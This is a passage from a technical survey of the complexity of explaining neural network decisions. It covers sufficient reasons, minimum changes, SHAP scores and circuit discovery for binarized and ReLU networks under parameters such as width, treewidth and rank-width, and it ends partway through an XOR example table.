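In a small example with three features and two neurons, the neurons' weights are (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1). Fixing x₁ at +1 gives partial sums of (1, 1). Letting x₂ be +1 or −1 changes them to (2, 0) or (0, 2). Letting x₃ vary too gives (3, −1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 3), so the four inputs produce three distinct pairs of sums. If each neuron outputs +1 when its sum is positive, and the network predicts class 1 when both neurons output +1, only (1, 1) gives class 1. The input (+1, +1, −1) is therefore in class 1, but fixing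 x₁ alone does not guarantee that class, so {x₁} is not a sufficient reason for the decision.

Each sum lies between −n and n, so there are at most (2n + 1)^W combinations. For n = 100 and W = 3, this is 201³, or about 8.1 million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs. The later layers depend only on which of the three neurons output +1, so eight runs through them are enough, regardless of their number or width. But raising W to 6 increases the bound to about 6.6 × 10¹³.

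This algorithm and its variants for other queries are elementary derivations, not published theorems. For a single neuron, it resembles the method by which Barceló and colleagues count the class 1 inputs of a perceptron with small weights. Three more queries need only small changes:

- For the minimum change, the algorithm stores with each combination the smallest number of flips that reaches it. In the example, the input (+1, +1, −1) reaches (1, 1) with no flips and (+1, −1, +1) reaches it with two, so the algorithm stores 0.
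- A subset-minimal sufficient reason takes n checks, each with some features fixed and the others free.
- For counting, the algorithm stores how many inputs lead to each combination.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason requires another idea, because there are too many sets of features to check one by one. In the given input, each feature adds −1 or +1 to each of the W sums, so there are at most 2^W different lists of contributions. Features with the same list form a group and are interchangeable, so whether a set is sufficient depends only on how many features it contains from each group. With three neurons and 100 features in eight groups of twelve or thirteen, there are about 1.1 billion combinations of counts to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰ sets. That is still impractical, but for fixed W the total time is polynomial.

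The same grouping gives a stronger result for checking and for the minimum change. The unknowns are the numbers of features to flip in each group, and every neuron's sum is a linear function of them. For each activation pattern of the first hidden layer that leads to the other class, the algorithm decides whether suitable whole numbers exist. Hendrik Lenstra proved that such integer programs are FPT in the number of unknowns, so for BNNs both queries are FPT in the width of the first hidden layer. With W = 3, there are at most eight integer programs with eight unknowns each. The result does not carry over directly to counting, because counting requires the number of solutions, which can be enormous.

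The running-sums algorithm also works for ReLU networks with yes/no features if the weights in the first hidden layer are integers between −C and C. There are at most (2Cn + 1)^W combinations of running sums, and the algorithm may have to run the later layers once for each. The weights in those later layers can have any size. In the subset sum network, C is so large that this bound is useless.

Trained networks may not need such precise weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment in which a single neuron with 256 inputs kept a test accuracy of 98.6% on images of handwritten digits when its weights had two digits. With weights up to 99, the neuron's weighted sum can take at most 50,689 values. Three such neurons allow about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ combinations of sums, and each additional digit multiplies the number of combinations by a larger factor as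 the layer gets wider.

### SHAP scores for binarized networks

In a BNN, a neuron with threshold R outputs +1 exactly when at least R of its inputs equal their weights. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores for BNNs is para-NP-hard when the parameter is depth, in XP when it is width, and FPT when it combines width and the largest threshold R. Limiting width could not help in this way for networks with ordinary weights, because computing SHAP scores is already intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

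Their hardness proof needs only one hidden layer. Each three-literal clause has a hidden neuron with weight +1 for each variable that appears as x and −1 for each that appears as ¬x. A true literal contributes +1 and a false one −1, so the sum is −3 if the clause is false and at least −1 otherwise. With bias 3/2, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when the clause is true. The output neuron assigns class 1 exactly when all clauses are true, so the inputs in class 1 are the satisfying assignments. Counting these assignments is #P-hard, and their number can be computed from SHAP scores for uniformly distributed inputs.

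The proof does not connect a clause's neuron to variables outside the clause. This is equivalent to a weight of 0, but the definition allows only −1 and +1. Giving each variable two features, x and x′, that should have the same value can close this gap. A clause neuron has the weights +1 and +1 for the literal x, and −1 and −1 for ¬x. For a variable outside the clause, the weights are +1 and −1, which cancel if x = x′. The weighted sum is then −6 if all three literals are false and at least −2 otherwise.

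Additional neurons must exclude inputs in which a variable's two features differ. Let dⱼ be the difference between the two features of variable j, and let D be the sum of these differences. Two neurons with opposite weights test whether D is 0, one for D ≥ 0 and one for D ≤ 0. For each variable j, reversing the weights of its two features changes the sum to D − 2dⱼ, and two more neurons test whether this is 0. If all these tests succeed, every dⱼ is 0. The network assigns class 1 only when all hidden neurons output +1, so the inputs in class 1 again correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments.

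Both versions use uniform inputs, so they cover every class of distributions that includes the uniform one. Marzouk and colleagues also state the result for empirical distributions, where the inputs come from a list of data points. That case needs a separate argument because a short list cannot represent the uniform distribution over 2ⁿ inputs.

### Tensor trains

The algorithm of Marzouk and colleagues uses tensor trains, a format from quantum physics for large tables. A function of n yes/no features has a table with 2ⁿ entries. A tensor train replaces this table with two matrices per feature, one for each value. Multiplying the matrices for the features' actual values from left to right, with a row vector at the start and a column vector at the end, gives the function's output.

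For example, if a neuron has weights +1 and −1 and R = 1, the row vector is (1, 0) until a feature equals its weight and (0, 1) from then on. If a feature equals its weight, its matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), which change either vector to (0, 1). Otherwise its matrix is the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged. For the input (−1, +1), neither feature matches, so the vector stays at (1, 0). For the other three inputs, it ends at (0, 1). The column vector picks out the second entry, which is 0 for (−1, +1) and 1 for the other three inputs.

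With a larger threshold, the vector has one entry for each possible count from 0 to R. The count can stop at R because further matches do not change the neuron's output. For W neurons, the vector needs an entry for every combination of counts, so its length is (R + 1)^W. With W = 3 and R = 5, the length is 216 for any number of features. The matrices serve the same purpose as the running sums, but with counts capped at R.

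Marzouk and colleagues handle the later layers by contracting the network backwards. If each hidden layer has three neurons, a table with eight entries gives the class for every pattern of outputs in the last hidden layer. They then compute which of these patterns each of the eight patterns in the previous layer produces, and look up its class. This gives a table for the previous layer, and they repeat the step until they reach the first hidden layer. They also describe a simpler version that runs the rest of the network once for each pattern in the first hidden layer. In both versions, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with depth.

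The conversion takes time R^W times a polynomial in the depth, the number of features and the number of values per feature. If R and W are both parameters, R^W depends only on them, which gives the FPT result. If only W is a parameter, R can be as large as the number of features n, so the bound is about n^W, which gives the XP result. The paper does not prove that SHAP is W[1]-hard with respect to width, so it might be FPT in width alone.

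For the SHAP score of feature i, the algorithm must also average over all sets of fixed features. It goes through the features and treats each one both as fixed at its given value and as random. Besides the neurons' counts, it keeps track of i and of how many features are fixed so far, because a set's weight in the SHAP formula depends only on its size. A single, longer tensor train can encode all of this.

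The random values can also be drawn from a tensor-train distribution, which allows some dependence between features, such as each feature depending on the previous one. Marzouk and colleagues average over the free features without conditioning on the fixed ones. For independent features, this gives the same scores as the definition used so far.

A chain of matrix multiplications can also run in parallel. With 100 matrices, multiplying neighbouring pairs at the same time leaves 50, then 25, and after seven rounds a single matrix. Marzouk and colleagues prove that polynomially many processors can compute SHAP scores for tensor trains in polylogarithmic time. The same holds for decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models, provided the linear models' parameters are not in the exponentially compressed form that makes subset sum hard.

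The FPT result is of limited use for dense networks. If a neuron is connected to 100 features by weights of −1 and +1, a random input matches about 50 of the weights. With R = 5, the neuron outputs +1 on all but about 3 in 10²⁴ inputs, so it hardly distinguishes between them. A small R is more natural if each neuron is connected to only a few features, and Marzouk and colleagues treat R as a measure of sparsity. But a small R is not enough to make counting tractable if width is unlimited. In a sparse network, one neuron per clause can test with R = 3 whether all three literals are false, and the output neuron can test with R = 1 whether any clause is false, so counting is #P-hard for these networks too.

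For wider networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes earlier exact methods as relying on every possible set of fixed features. Its method divides these sets into branches, computes upper and lower bounds on a feature's contribution in each branch, and keeps splitting the branches until the bounds on the score are close enough. For ReLU networks, it can stop early where the contribution becomes linear, but this does not guarantee polynomial time in the worst case.

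### Why some results blame width and others depth

Marzouk and colleagues conclude that "width — rather than depth — emerges as the primary computational bottleneck" for SHAP on BNNs. Barceló and colleagues prove, under a standard type of assumption, that finding a minimum change is harder for sufficiently deep networks than for shallow ones. These conclusions can both be right, only partly because they concern different queries.

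In the SHAP result, the parameters are depth and width, and para-NP-hardness with respect to depth does not show whether additional layers make the problem harder. Barceló and colleagues instead use the number k of allowed flips as the parameter and compare networks of different fixed depths. Their networks have short weights, but the width is unlimited and grows with the circuit that the network encodes.

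For the minimum change, one can see both effects. It is NP-hard for BNNs with one hidden layer, but FPT in the width of the first hidden layer for BNNs of any depth. In wide networks, more layers can still increase the difficulty when k is the parameter. With yes/no features, the limits on depth and width compare as follows:

| Network | Checking a reason | Minimum change | Minimum reason | SHAP |
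|---|---|---|---|---|
| two hidden layers, small weights, any width | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-hard |
| three ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, large weights | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-hard |
| BNN with W neurons in the first hidden layer, any depth | FPT in W | FPT in W | XP in W | XP in W |

Measurements on BNNs also suggest that width matters more than depth. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which compiles BNNs into decision diagrams, reports that its running time probably depends mainly on the number of hidden neurons per layer, while the number of layers had no consistent effect.

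For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, the opposite conclusion can hold. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a ReLU network of width 4 that repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, and conclude that "certification cost scales along depth, or number of steps, and not along width". The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region reaches another region, and it gets harder as the permitted number of repetitions grows. If the bound on repetitions is written in tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, twenty digits already allow about a million repetitions, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP for exponential time. Without a bound, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

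The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. One real number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, a second stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space. A fourth becomes positive if the network reads a digit that cannot belong to a valid tape and stays positive from then on, which prevents invalid starting points from being accepted as solutions.

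An ordinary MLP has a fixed number of layers, so the undecidability result does not apply to it, but the NP-completeness result for width 4 does. Bournez and colleagues prove that counting the inputs with output 0 is #P-complete at width 3 if the inputs are restricted to numbers that encode assignments. Whether a similar result holds for all real inputs between 0 and 1 is open.

A narrow ReLU layer can pass on more information than a narrow BNN layer. Four binarized neurons have 16 possible output patterns, so later layers can distinguish at most 16 groups of inputs. Four ReLU neurons can pass on numbers with arbitrarily many digits, and additional layers can extract those digits one by one. But with yes/no features and small weights, a narrow first hidden layer of ReLU neurons can output only polynomially many combinations of values, so later layers can distinguish only polynomially many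 groups of inputs.

The same contrast appears when a network is repeatedly fed its own output. A BNN with four inputs and four outputs has only 16 possible patterns, so it must return to an earlier one after at most 16 repetitions. An algorithm can therefore follow the sequence from each starting pattern until a pattern recurs, even if the number of repetitions is unbounded.

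## The connection graph: treewidth, rank-width and majority gates

The running-sums algorithm for BNNs is practical only if the first hidden layer has very few neurons. But a much wider layer can be easy to handle if each neuron has few connections and those connections form a simple pattern. Treewidth measures how simple the pattern is.

### A wide network that is almost a tree

An example network has 100 yes/no features in a row and 99 hidden neurons. Neuron hᵢ reads only xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ and outputs 1 if both are 1. The output neuron o gives class 1 if at least one hidden neuron outputs 1, so an input is in class 1 exactly when two neighbouring features are both 1.

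A tree decomposition of this network consists of the groups

{o, x₁, h₁}, {o, h₁, x₂}, {o, x₂, h₂}, {o, h₂, x₃}, …

arranged in a line. Every connection lies inside a group, and the groups that share a node are next to each other. The largest group has three nodes, so the treewidth is at most 2. It is exactly 2 because only graphs without cycles have treewidth 1, and o, h₁, x₂ and h₂ form a cycle. The width of the network is 99.

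An algorithm can move along the line and track only the value of the latest feature and whether any hidden neuron has been active so far, since nothing else affects later groups. To find the minimum change, it stores the smallest number of flips that leads to each of the four combinations. For the all-zeros input, the minimum is 2 flips.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason requires a larger table, because the algorithm has to choose which features to fix and also account for every value the free features can take. For each *set* of combinations, it stores the smallest number of fixed features that leaves exactly those combinations reachable. Four combinations form only 16 sets, so this is still fast. For the all-zeros input, no two neighbouring features may both be free, and the smallest sufficient reason has 50 features, for example every second one.

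### Treewidth and rank-width of dense networks

In a fully connected network with at least two hidden layers of w neurons each, the treewidth is at least w. In any tree decomposition of two adjacent hidden layers, we can remove every group that lies inside a neighbouring one. A group at the end of the tree then contains a node that appears in no other group. All w neighbours of this node must also be in that group, so it has at least w + 1 nodes. Adding the rest of the network cannot lower the treewidth.

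The treewidth is also at most 2w − 1. Each pair of adjacent hidden layers forms a group of 2w nodes. Each feature forms a separate group with the first hidden layer, and the output neuron forms one with the last. With 100 neurons per layer, the treewidth is between 100 and 199, so for dense networks treewidth adds little information beyond width.

Treewidth is a separate parameter only for sparse networks, and *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* (2018) uses it as a measure of sparsity. However, a network with few connections per neuron can still have high treewidth. Suppose each hidden neuron reads a 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 image. Merging each neuron with one of its pixels produces a graph that contains a 27 × 27 grid. A k × k grid has treewidth k, and merging connected nodes never raises the treewidth, so the network's treewidth is at least 27. Some group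 therefore has at least 28 nodes, enough for 268 million combinations of yes/no values.

Rank-width can be small even for dense graphs. To define it, we split the nodes into two parts and make a table of 0s and 1s showing which nodes in one part connect to which nodes in the other. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which we can get all the others by adding modulo 2. A graph has small rank-width if we can keep splitting it, down to single nodes, so that every split gives a table of small rank.

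If we split a fully connected network layer by layer, the adjacency matrix between the two sides of each split has at most two different non-zero rows, so the network's rank-width is at most 2, whatever its width and depth. Small treewidth also implies small rank-width. Ordyniak and colleagues use the fact that a graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3 · 2^(t−1), which gives a bound of 6 for the row network (t = 2).

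### The theorem for Boolean circuits

The circuits of Ordyniak and colleagues have AND, OR and NOT gates as well as majority gates. Each majority gate has its own threshold t and outputs 1 if at least t of its incoming signals are 1, whereas the gates of the W(Maj)-hierarchy always require more than half. The theorem states that for every constant c, four explanation problems are FPT in the rank-width for circuits with at most c majority gates:

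- finding a minimum sufficient reason
- finding a minimum change
- finding the fewest feature values that guarantee a given class for every input that has them
- finding the fewest feature values that rule out a given class

With two classes, ruling out class 1 means guaranteeing class 0, so the last two problems are essentially the same.

The intended applications include models such as decision trees. A tree can be written as a circuit with one AND gate for each leaf of the rarer class and an OR gate that combines their outputs. Removing these AND gates leaves a graph without cycles, so the treewidth is at most their number plus 1. An ensemble needs only one majority gate, for the vote. All four problems are therefore FPT for tree ensembles when parameterized by the number of trees together with the largest number of rarer-class leaves in any tree.

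Ordyniak and colleagues proved the theorem in 2024 and also applied it to ordered decision diagrams, in which every path tests the features in the same order. The 2025 revision is Part I of two and leaves the diagrams to Part II, which was unpublished at the time. Neither version applies the theorem to neural networks.

The proof expresses each problem as a formula in monadic second-order logic, which allows "there is" and "for all" statements about gates and sets of gates. A set A of gates is consistent if some input gives value 1 to exactly the gates in A. The formula for consistency requires an AND gate to be in A exactly when all gates that feed it are in A, with similar conditions for OR and NOT gates. For a majority gate with threshold t, the logic needs an extra expression |N| ≥ t, where N is the set of gates in A that feed it.

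A set S of features is then a sufficient reason if the output gate has the same value as on the given input in *every* consistent set A that agrees with that input on S. Flipping the features in S changes the class if the output gate has the other value in *some* consistent set for the flipped input. The length of the formulas expressing these conditions depends on c but not on the size of the circuit.

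*A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* (Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke, 2022) gives the algorithm that evaluates a formula with such size conditions. Like the algorithm for the row network, it works through a decomposition of the graph from small parts to larger ones. It treats partial solutions as equivalent if the same choices in the rest of the graph complete them, and keeps only the best from each set of equivalent solutions. Another algorithm finds a decomposition whose rank-width is at most about three times the minimum, so the input need not include one.

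For a fixed formula and fixed rank-width, the running time is n³ multiplied by a power of each threshold in the formula. A threshold can be as large as n, so each additional majority gate can raise the exponent of n, which is why the theorem requires the number of majority gates to be constant.

### Large thresholds and the minimum sufficient reason

The logic of Bergougnoux and colleagues allows only existential quantifiers ("there is") over sets. The formula for the minimum change has this form, but the formula for sufficient reasons quantifies over every consistent set. Ordyniak and colleagues apply the algorithm to both formulas.

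This matters in the row network because the algorithm had to keep track of sets of reachable combinations to find a minimum sufficient reason. If a majority gate has 100 incoming signals, its count can take 101 values, and there are 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of those values.

An elementary reduction from Vertex Cover shows that the difficulty is real and not just a gap in the proof. Take a triangle with nodes a, b and c. Each node and each edge gets a feature with a weight:

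| Feature | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 11 | 12 | 15 | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The circuit outputs 1 exactly when the weights of the features with value 1 add up to 70. Only three selections of features have this total, and each consists of an edge and its two ends, such as 11 + 12 + 47. A set of features is therefore a sufficient reason for the all-zeros input exactly when it contains at least one feature from each selection. Replacing an edge's feature with one of its ends never makes the set larger or insufficient, so the smallest sufficient reason has as many features as the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, which is 2 here.

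The same construction works for every graph, with weights that grow only polynomially. The node weights are S + q, where S is large and the small numbers q form a Sidon set, so different pairs of nodes have different sums. The edge between nodes with numbers q and q′ has weight 5S − q − q′, and the target is 7S. In the triangle, S is 10 and the q values are 1, 2 and 5.

To give a feature the weight 11, the circuit sends it through eleven gates that copy its value. Two majority gates then test whether the total is exactly 70. One is active when the total is at least 70, the other when it is at least 71, and the circuit outputs 1 if only the first is active. Removing these two gates leaves a graph with no cycles, so the circuit's treewidth is at most 3. If the theorem held for minimum sufficient reasons with arbitrary thresholds, it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for Vertex Cover, and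 P would equal NP.

The theorem holds for all four problems if the parameter also bounds the thresholds. The condition "at least three incoming signals are 1" can then be written as "there are three different active gates that feed this one", which requires no counting. Older theorems cover every formula of this kind, including those with "for all" quantifiers. The ensemble results still hold because the threshold of the vote is just over half the number of trees, and the number of trees is part of the parameter. However, the running time for general formulas can grow as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the formula, so an FPT algorithm of this kind may be impractical.

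### Binarized networks as circuits

If we write −1 as 0, a binarized neuron with threshold R becomes a majority gate with the same threshold. An input with weight +1 goes directly into the gate, and an input with weight −1 first passes through a NOT gate.

In one example BNN, the two hidden neurons have weights (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1), and each outputs +1 when its weighted sum is positive. This happens when at least two of the three inputs equal their weights. The first neuron therefore becomes a majority gate that reads x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the second becomes one that reads x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃, both with threshold 2. The output neuron is active only when both hidden neurons are, so it becomes an AND gate. For the input (+1, +1, −1), each majority gate receives two 1s, so the circuit outputs 1, as the network does.

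This translation and its consequences are inferences from the theorem, and they add little for dense networks. Three fully connected hidden layers of 100 neurons become about 300 majority gates, far too many for the theorem to be useful. The theorem covers a BNN with a constant number W of neurons in the first hidden layer, because at most 2^W AND gates and an OR gate can replace all later layers. But the running-sums algorithm already handles these networks, including their minimum sufficient reasons.

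The low rank-width of fully connected networks does not make their decisions easier to explain either. In the circuit, the sign of each weight determines whether a neuron takes a feature or its negation as input. This makes the regular pattern of connections between two layers irregular, and the signs can be chosen so that the circuit contains a large grid, which has high rank-width.

Sparse BNNs, with weights of 0 for missing connections, are more promising. Suppose every neuron has at most d incoming connections. We can then replace each neuron's majority gate with an OR of at most 2ᵈ AND gates, one for each input pattern on which the neuron outputs +1. If we put these gates into every group that contained the neuron, the circuit's treewidth stays below a bound that depends only on d and the network's treewidth. The circuit has no majority gates, so all four problems are FPT in d and the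 treewidth together, with any number of neurons. A neuron that computes an AND or OR may have more than d incoming connections, as the output neuron of the row network does.

Treewidth still helps with checking sufficient reasons and finding a minimum change when neurons have many connections and arbitrary thresholds. For each neuron in the current group, an algorithm guesses the neuron's output and counts how many inputs have matched their weights so far. When the neuron leaves the group for good, the algorithm compares the count with R, discards the entry if the guess was wrong, and deletes the count. With at most m connections into each neuron and treewidth t, the table has at most (2(m + 1))^(t+1) entries, or about 8.2 million for m = 100 and t = 2. Both queries are therefore in XP for treewidth, even if the number of neurons is unlimited. If the table stores numbers of inputs instead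 of numbers of flips, and also records how many features are fixed, it gives SHAP scores for independent features.

A reduction from Multicolored Clique with k colours shows that an FPT algorithm is unlikely for these networks. The reduction creates a feature for every node and every edge of the input graph. The network then checks that exactly one node is selected for each colour and exactly one edge for each pair of colours.

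The network must also check that the selected edges end at the selected nodes. The nodes are numbered from 1 to N. A selected node contributes its number, and a selected edge contributes N minus the number of its endpoint of the same colour, so the total is N exactly when the two nodes are the same. Each check takes two threshold neurons, as in the Vertex Cover reduction, for a total of 3k² − k. Removing these neurons leaves a graph without cycles, so the treewidth is bounded in terms of k. The all-zeros input is in class 0, and an input of class 1 exists exactly when the graph has the required clique. An FPT algorithm for either query would therefore imply FPT = W[1], even if the parameter combined the treewidth with the number of these threshold neurons.

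### ReLU networks

A gate in a Boolean circuit has two possible values, so a group of t + 1 gates has at most 2^(t+1) combinations of values. A ReLU neuron can output a number with many digits, so a table of these combinations can be large even for a small group of neurons.

The subset sum network, with its two hidden neurons, has treewidth 2, yet checking a sufficient reason and finding a minimum change are both hard for it. Checking is easy at treewidth 1, where the graph has no cycles and each feature has at most one path to the output. Raising a feature can then push the output in only one direction, which depends on the signs of the weights along the path. To check a sufficient reason, one sets every free feature to its worst value and runs the network once.

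| Network | Checking and minimum change | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| BNN, at most d connections into each neuron | FPT in d and treewidth | FPT in d and treewidth |
| BNN, any number of connections | XP in treewidth, not FPT unless FPT = W[1] | NP-hard at treewidth 3 |
| ReLU, yes/no features, large weights | hard at treewidth 2 | Σ₂ᵖ-hard at treewidth 3 |

The last entry comes from the network with three ReLU neurons that encodes the two-list version of subset sum.

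Real-valued features also make checking a sufficient reason hard, even when treewidth is small. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer has treewidth at most d + 1, however many hidden neurons it has. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[1]-hard in d for such networks, so checking a sufficient reason cannot be FPT in treewidth unless FPT = W[1]. With unlimited depth, it cannot even be in XP unless P = NP, because the problem that is NP-complete for ReLU networks of width 4 with a single real input involves networks of treewidth at most 7, by the bound 2w − 1.

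For ReLU networks with yes/no features, the obstacle disappears if all weights and biases are integers and every weighted sum stays between −B and B. The algorithm for BNNs then works with partial sums instead of counts, and for fixed treewidth its running time is polynomial in B and the network's size.

Most work on the parameterized complexity of neural networks concerns training, which means finding weights that fit given data. Ganian's survey *Parameterized Complexity in Machine Learning* (2025) deals mainly with Bayesian networks, data completion and neural network training. Treewidth also helps in training when the network's numbers come from a limited range. *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian et al., 2026) shows that for ReLU networks in which all numbers are quantized, limiting depth and width does not make training fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), even in the binary case.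 Training becomes FPT when the parameter combines the number of inputs, the width, and either the number of outputs or the permitted error. Treewidth can replace width in this result.

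## Explaining a decision by parts of the network: hardness under combined parameters

An explanation can name neurons inside the network instead of input features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how networks compute their outputs, look for circuits, which are small parts of a trained network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest. These circuits are different from logical circuits made of AND, OR and majority gates.

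A circuit of an MLP consists of a subset of its neurons and all the connections between them. It always includes the input and output neurons, and every neuron outside it outputs 0. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same class as the whole network, and globally sufficient if it does so for every input.

In the example network with s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃, the hidden neurons relu(s − 8) and relu(8 − s) output 0 and 8 for the input (0,0,0). Removing the first neuron changes nothing, so the circuit with only the second hidden neuron is sufficient for this input. It is not globally sufficient, because for (0,1,1), where s = 12, removing the first neuron changes the step function's input from −3½ to ½ and the class from 0 to 1.

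### One input or all inputs

Checking whether a circuit is sufficient for one input takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, so finding a sufficient circuit with a limited number of neurons is in NP. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that this problem is NP-complete, and that it becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must be globally sufficient.

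The order is reversed for input features, where a minimum sufficient reason is harder to find for one decision than for all inputs. A sufficient reason for one decision must hold for all values of the free features, whereas a circuit for one input has to work only on that input. A network can also have many subset-minimal global circuits but only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, so finding the smallest global circuit still requires a search among them.

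The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an always-true formula in disjunctive normal form can be cut to k of its terms and stay always true. For example, the first two terms of x₁ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ are enough. The network computes each term with its own neurons, so choosing a circuit means choosing terms. An extra neuron checks that all the neurons for the literals are present, so a circuit can't be made smaller by leaving any of them out.

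Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that match the model on a test set often fail on other inputs. The worst-case result is consistent with such failures, but it does not show that the gap causes them in any particular network.

### A clique hidden in a network with two hidden layers

Adolfi and colleagues consider seven quantities: the number of layers, the width of the largest layer, the total number of neurons, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the largest bias. Each can be measured for the given network and for the circuit, which makes fourteen parameters. Finding a sufficient circuit remains W[1]-hard even when all of these are combined except the given network's width and total number of neurons.

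The proof translates the Clique problem into a network with one input neuron and two hidden layers:

1. The first hidden layer has a neuron for every node of the graph. It copies the input, so it outputs 1 when the input is 1.
2. The second hidden layer has a neuron for every edge. It computes relu(u + v − 1), where u and v are the outputs of the neurons for its two ends, so it outputs 1 only if both are present and active.
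3. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons, subtracts k(k − 1)/2, which is the number of edges in a clique of size k, and applies the step function.
4. The circuit may contain at most k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden neurons.

An example is k = 3 and the graph with nodes a, b, c and d and edges ab, ac, bc and cd. For the input 1, all four edge neurons are active, so the step function receives 4 − 3 = 1 and the class is 1. A circuit may keep up to six of the eight hidden neurons. If it keeps a, b, c and the three edges between them, the step function receives 0 and the class is still 1. If it keeps the edges ac, bc and cd instead, it needs all four node neurons and exceeds the limit with seven neurons. Without d, the neuron for cd would output relu(1 + 0 − 1) = 0.

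In general, a sufficient circuit needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons. The size limit then allows at most k node neurons, and k nodes can have that many edges between them only if they form a clique.

All non-zero weights in this network are 1, and there are always two hidden layers, one input and one output. The largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k, and only the width of the given network grows with the graph. An FPT algorithm for the twelve parameters would therefore find cliques in FPT time, which would imply FPT = W[1]. The network is easy to run because it has small weights and few layers, but choosing among its many neurons is hard.

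The same network can be used to prove hardness for globally sufficient circuits. It has a single yes/no feature, so there are only two possible inputs. For the input 0, every hidden neuron outputs 0, so the network and every circuit give class 0, and global sufficiency depends only on the input 1. Every query about features is trivial for this network, but finding a small circuit is still hard.

Finding a minimum sufficient circuit for one input is NP-hard with two hidden layers but takes polynomial time with one. In a network with one hidden layer and one output neuron, removing a hidden neuron does not affect the others, so each makes a fixed contribution to the final sum. One can then sort the neurons by contribution, like the features of a perceptron. This sorting argument is an elementary observation, not one of the paper's theorems.

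### Other queries and tractable combinations

Adolfi and colleagues study several other ways to pick out important neurons:

- Ablation removes at most k neurons to change the output.
- Clamping fixes at most k neurons at a given value to change the output.
- Patching replaces the values of at most k neurons with those they have on another input, so that the network gives that input's output.
- A necessary circuit is a set of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.
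- The robustness query asks whether the output stays the same whenever at most k neurons from a given set H are removed.

They also include the minimum sufficient reason, where k is the number of features. In the table below, the last two columns describe the version for one input. "Size" means the total number of neurons in the circuit for sufficient circuits, and k for the other queries.

| Query | One input | All inputs | Parameters taken together | Result |
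|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, size and all other measures of the circuit | W[1]-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard | layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, size | W[1]-hard |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard | layers, outputs, weights, biases, size | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | layers, outputs, weights, biases, size | W[2]-hard |
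| Necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | layers, inputs, outputs, weights, size | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, size | coW[1]-hard |
| Sufficient reason | NP-hard | not studied | layers, outputs, weights, biases, size | W[1]-hard |

The ablation proof also encodes a clique. Each node neuron has a suppressor that keeps it at 0 through a connection with weight −2. Removing k suppressors activates k node neurons, and the class changes only if those nodes form a clique.

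Adolfi and colleagues emphasize that the sufficient-reason problem is hard even with just one hidden layer. The clause construction gives a stronger result in one respect. It makes the problem hard even at size 0, so an FPT algorithm for the same parameters would imply P = NP.

Approximating the smallest circuits is also hard. Unless P = NP, no family of polynomial-time algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the size of the smallest sufficient circuit. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a necessary circuit whose size is within a fixed factor, such as ten times the minimum.

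Finding a sufficient circuit is FPT in the total number of neurons, because an algorithm can try every subset. It is also FPT in depth and width together, since their product bounds the number of neurons. A network with 30 hidden neurons has about a billion subsets of them, and one with ten hidden layers of ten neurons each has about 10³⁰, so this algorithm is useful only for tiny networks. Robustness is FPT in the size of H for one input, and in the size of H and the number of input neurons together for all inputs.

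These results do not cover networks with limited width and any number of layers. For a BNN and a single input, a simple algorithm can process the layers in order. Each neuron outputs −1 or +1, or 0 if it is not in the circuit, so a layer of width w has at most 3ʷ output patterns. For each pattern, the algorithm stores the smallest number of neurons that produces it, then tries all 2ʷ choices of neurons in the next layer. At width 5, this takes at most 7,776 combinations per layer, whereas a network with 100 such layers has 2⁵⁰⁰ circuits. Finding a minimum sufficient circuit for one input is therefore FPT in width for BNNs of any depth. The method does not directly extend to ReLU networks, where the number of possible output patterns can grow exponentially with depth.

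### Asking only for a subset-minimal circuit

Dropping features one at a time always leads to a subset-minimal sufficient reason, but the same procedure can fail for circuits, because adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with six components that feed an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

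| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

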